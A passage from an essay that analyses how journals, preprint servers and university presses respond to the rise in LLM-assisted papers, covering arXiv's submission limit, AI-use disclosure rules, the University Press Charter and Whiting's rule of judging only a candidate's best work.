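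We shouldn't expect arXiv's limit to have a large effect, because few people write 24 papers a year. The arXiv authors whom Kusumegi and colleagues studied had averaged 2.4 a year before they took up LLMs. *The Accounting Review*'s quota is much stricter, at eight submissions in two years compared with arXiv's 48. Suppose that in one month 500 people submit eight papers each to arXiv and 36,000 people submit one each, for a total of 40,000. The limit would cut the first group's submissions from 4,000 to 1,000, which would reduce the total by 7.5%. If everyone else's submissions kept growing at 40% a year, the total would be back at 40,000 in about three months. The limit would still save moderators time if those 500 people had been taking up much of it.

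The limit is also easy to get around. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Prachee Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, points out that a paper mill can do the same. She thinks the limit will instead affect people who did nothing wrong, such as a lab with three papers to post after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters.

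Avasthi mainly objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Researchers with AI tools and automated labs may get from one result to the next in days, and she thinks they are often the ones who should be working in the open. She also objects that arXiv wants finished, polished papers, when preprint servers exist to let authors decide what is ready to share, including a failed experiment or a single figure with its data.

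She is right that the limit is a blunt response to a problem that a small group causes, but arXiv had already tried narrower measures. According to Gault, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked LLM output, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) suggests. A numerical limit is much easier to apply because arXiv doesn't have to judge a paper's quality or who wrote what.

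Avasthi would prefer to use AI for the moderation. Authors would attach data, code and version histories, and software would check whether the statistics match the data. Well-documented papers would go through quickly, and others would wait for a closer look. This seems promising for computational work, but building such a system once wouldn't be enough. Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that finding tools is less difficult than testing and installing them, because they soon stop being useful as AI changes and users adapt.

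Philip Cohen (2026), director of the social science preprint server SocArXiv, describes how it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators and partly to gain time to write an AI policy. It made case-by-case exceptions for empirical research on AI in society. A paper's topic is easy to identify, but it is a poor guide to whether an LLM wrote the paper or whether the work is good.

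### Telling readers about AI use

Nearly all publishers now have disclosure rules. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites a tracker of 50 policies from publishers and scholarly societies, of which 46 ruled out AI authorship and 45 required authors to disclose AI use. In August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction. The idea is that readers can't judge a paper properly without knowing how its authors produced it.

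Few authors comply with disclosure requirements. Blake reports a *PNAS* analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1% (about 75 papers) explicitly disclosed AI use in the methods or acknowledgements. If a fifth of the papers involved an LLM, about one in 200 of those disclosed it, and if half did, about one in 500.

Not all the authors who disclosed nothing broke a rule. Some of the papers predate the rules, and a search of methods and acknowledgements could miss the separate declaration that Elsevier now requires. Many authors may also have used an LLM only to polish their English, which Springer Nature exempted from disclosure until August 2026 and now recommends disclosing. But if a fifth of the papers involved an LLM and nine in ten of those needed no statement, only one in 20 of the papers that needed a statement would have had one.

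Some authors probably don't know what they have to disclose, since the rules differ between journals and keep changing. Others might reasonably fear that a disclosure will make an editor suspicious. The journal *Ethics* treats presenting an LLM's sentences as one's own as plagiarism, and one NeurIPS track rejected 178 submissions for substantial AI use.

To see how the incentives work, suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance if its author says nothing and 25% if they disclose AI use. Suppose also that a retraction would cost the author ten times what a publication is worth. If *q* is the chance that a journal discovers the AI use in a published paper and retracts it, saying nothing is worth

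0.30 × (1 − 10*q*)

publications, and disclosing is worth 0.25. An author who thinks only about their career should disclose if *q* is more than about 1.7%.

I have no evidence for the 5-point penalty, but *q* is probably very small.

Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with invented references that Topaz's team found, even though an invented reference is much easier to prove than undisclosed AI use. Elsevier screens submissions to nearly 2,000 journals and sends suspicious ones to human analysts. But in August 2026 the US Office of Research Integrity advised that a detector's result should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct. That advice is sensible, given how easily software can disguise LLM text, but it leaves journals with little to threaten authors with.

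Authors who disclose AI use anyway are probably more scrupulous than average, so an editor who treats disclosure as a warning sign will tend to penalise careful authors and miss careless ones.

Better compliance would help readers only if the statements were informative. If most papers in a field include a statement that the authors used AI to improve readability, readers learn almost nothing from it about any one paper. Avasthi's post against the arXiv limit has a more informative statement. She says that she complained to Claude, had it organise her complaints and ideas into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft where she disagreed. Readers learn that the objections are hers and that some of the wording may be Claude's.

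Even a perfect statement disclosing AI use would leave most of the problems unsolved, because it doesn't make anyone check a reference or care whether a conclusion is true. In Earp and colleagues' example, an LLM gives an author an argument that came from a forgotten paper by Smith. Disclosure would stop the author from taking credit for the argument, but Smith would still go uncited.

### The university presses' charter

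In November 2026, a group of seven university presses led by Cambridge and Bristol launched a University Press Charter. According to the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026), 138 publishers from 31 countries have signed it. The founders invite signatories to show what they have done to put quality and integrity above volume, keep human judgement at the centre of their work, be more open about publishing costs, widen access to knowledge, and give fair recognition for work such as peer review.

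Mandy Hill, who runs Cambridge University Press, gives the reasoning in the founders' press release, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Lord, 2026). She says people are producing more papers more quickly, some publishers don't make rigorous review a priority, and readers trust the results less. University presses generally put any surplus back into publishing and the academic mission instead of paying shareholders, so they may find it easier to reject papers. But a press that charges authors a fee for each article still loses income if it publishes fewer.

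The charter is only a few weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. One objection is that its commitments are vague. An editor could keep human judgement at the centre and still decide to accept a paper written by an LLM. An article in the magazine of the AAUP, an association of American professors, makes a much stronger demand, that journals and university presses commit to publishing human-authored work. The charter is also voluntary, so authors whom a signatory rejects can submit to a publisher that hasn't signed.

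The charter may matter more as a way to start negotiations. Cambridge, Bristol and several others are planning talks with British funders, universities and policymakers (Albanese, 2026, *Facing Uncertainty, University Press ‘Charter’ Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing*). Signatories also commit to supporting responsible research assessment, which those institutions largely control.

### Judging fewer papers

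In 2015 the philosopher Jennifer Whiting proposed "slow philosophy". Candidates for tenure or promotion would choose 50,000 to 80,000 words of their best published work (three to five articles or a book), and the committee would ignore everything else. Whiting wanted to make it easier to combine research with family and civic responsibilities. Another philosopher revived the proposal in 2026 because LLMs are much better at helping people produce barely publishable papers than important ones.

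If a committee counts papers, every publication helps, but under Whiting's rule a sixth article helps only if it is better than one of the five the candidate would otherwise have chosen. Writing a lot could still help, because it gives the candidate more to choose from. Suppose the quality of each paper is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A candidate who publishes five papers can show the committee an average quality of 5, and one who publishes 20 and picks the best five can show about 8.6. But if the papers are all safe, with a quality between 4 and 6, publishing 20 raises the average only from 5 to 5.7.

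So the rule would remove most of the reward for mass-producing safe papers and give people a reason to attempt work that might turn out very good or very bad. Metcalf blames nearly the opposite incentive for safe, technical and insular scholarship. The rule would work only if journals were willing to publish the bold papers and committees could recognise the good ones.

When Whiting first made the proposal, commenters mainly worried that it would penalise academics who do a lot of good-enough work. Its defenders reply that the present system favours such work so heavily that some correction is worthwhile, and that departments could assess public philosophy separately. Another difficulty is that a candidate's selection takes between three and five and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for a tenure decision but not for a job with 200 applicants.

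The task force at *Organization Science* also wants universities to reward quality over quantity, and *More Versus Better, Part III* explains why they find this hard. A management scholar may struggle to judge an accounting paper, and each promotion case then goes up to people who know even less about the field. They can all understand a count of publications. Universities also worry that more subjective decisions would seem unfair and could lead to lawsuits. A university that stopped rewarding publication counts on its own might also fall in the rankings and attract fewer students and donors.

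The task force lists options for journals without recommending any of them. Editors could use detectors to decide which manuscripts need a closer look, and AI tools could check technical points before a paper goes to referees. Journals could charge for submissions or limit them. They could also say openly that they want ambitious research, even if it is messier than a formulaic paper. High rejection rates might solve the problem by themselves as authors learn that AI-written papers fail, but the task force doubts this will happen soon under current incentives.

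Of these suggestions, asking for ambitious work bears most directly on Metcalf's prediction. It may achieve little if the same cautious referees judge the submissions, and reserving space would do more. In the earlier example of a field with 100 journal places, editors who reserved ten places for good radical papers would publish all ten of them, however many safe papers LLMs helped to produce. But editors would have to identify which papers were both radical and good, and authors would soon learn to present minor additions, such as a fourth condition on when a promise binds, as radical breaks.

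### Choosing between the measures

Someone who mainly worries about volume has good reason to favour submission limits, fees and Whiting's rule, because they work even if nobody can tell whether an LLM wrote a paper. But they wouldn't stop Paul, the imagined author who submits an LLM's ethics paper without reading it, because he submits only one. Limits can also discourage the wrong papers. If a rejection uses up a slot, an author with one strange paper and two conventional ones has a reason to send the conventional ones, and a lab may hold back a negative result, which is already a scarce kind of paper. Few authors will face this choice at two papers a month, but a limit strict enough to reduce volume much would force it on many more.

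For someone who fears insincerity, Paul is the main problem. Detailed disclosure would help a little, and so would bans for unchecked LLM output. Asking authors for their drafts and an explanation of the argument, as Karr and colleagues suggest, would reveal far more, but it would take a lot of editors' time, which rising submissions have made scarce. The AAUP article's demand for human-authored work is simpler, but if journals applied it to wording, it would penalize authors who think through every argument in Serbian and have an LLM translate it into English.

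Someone who judges papers by content alone would reject a human-only rule and spend the money on better checks, such as verifying references and rerunning code. They could accept disclosure if editors kept the statement from referees until the decision was made, although a referee who thinks authorship is evidence of quality would want to read the statement before judging the paper. Better checks would help some fields much more than others. If journals adopted Avasthi's system, a paper with its data and code attached would go through quickly, while a historian's reading of unscanned letters would still have to wait for an expert with time to read it.
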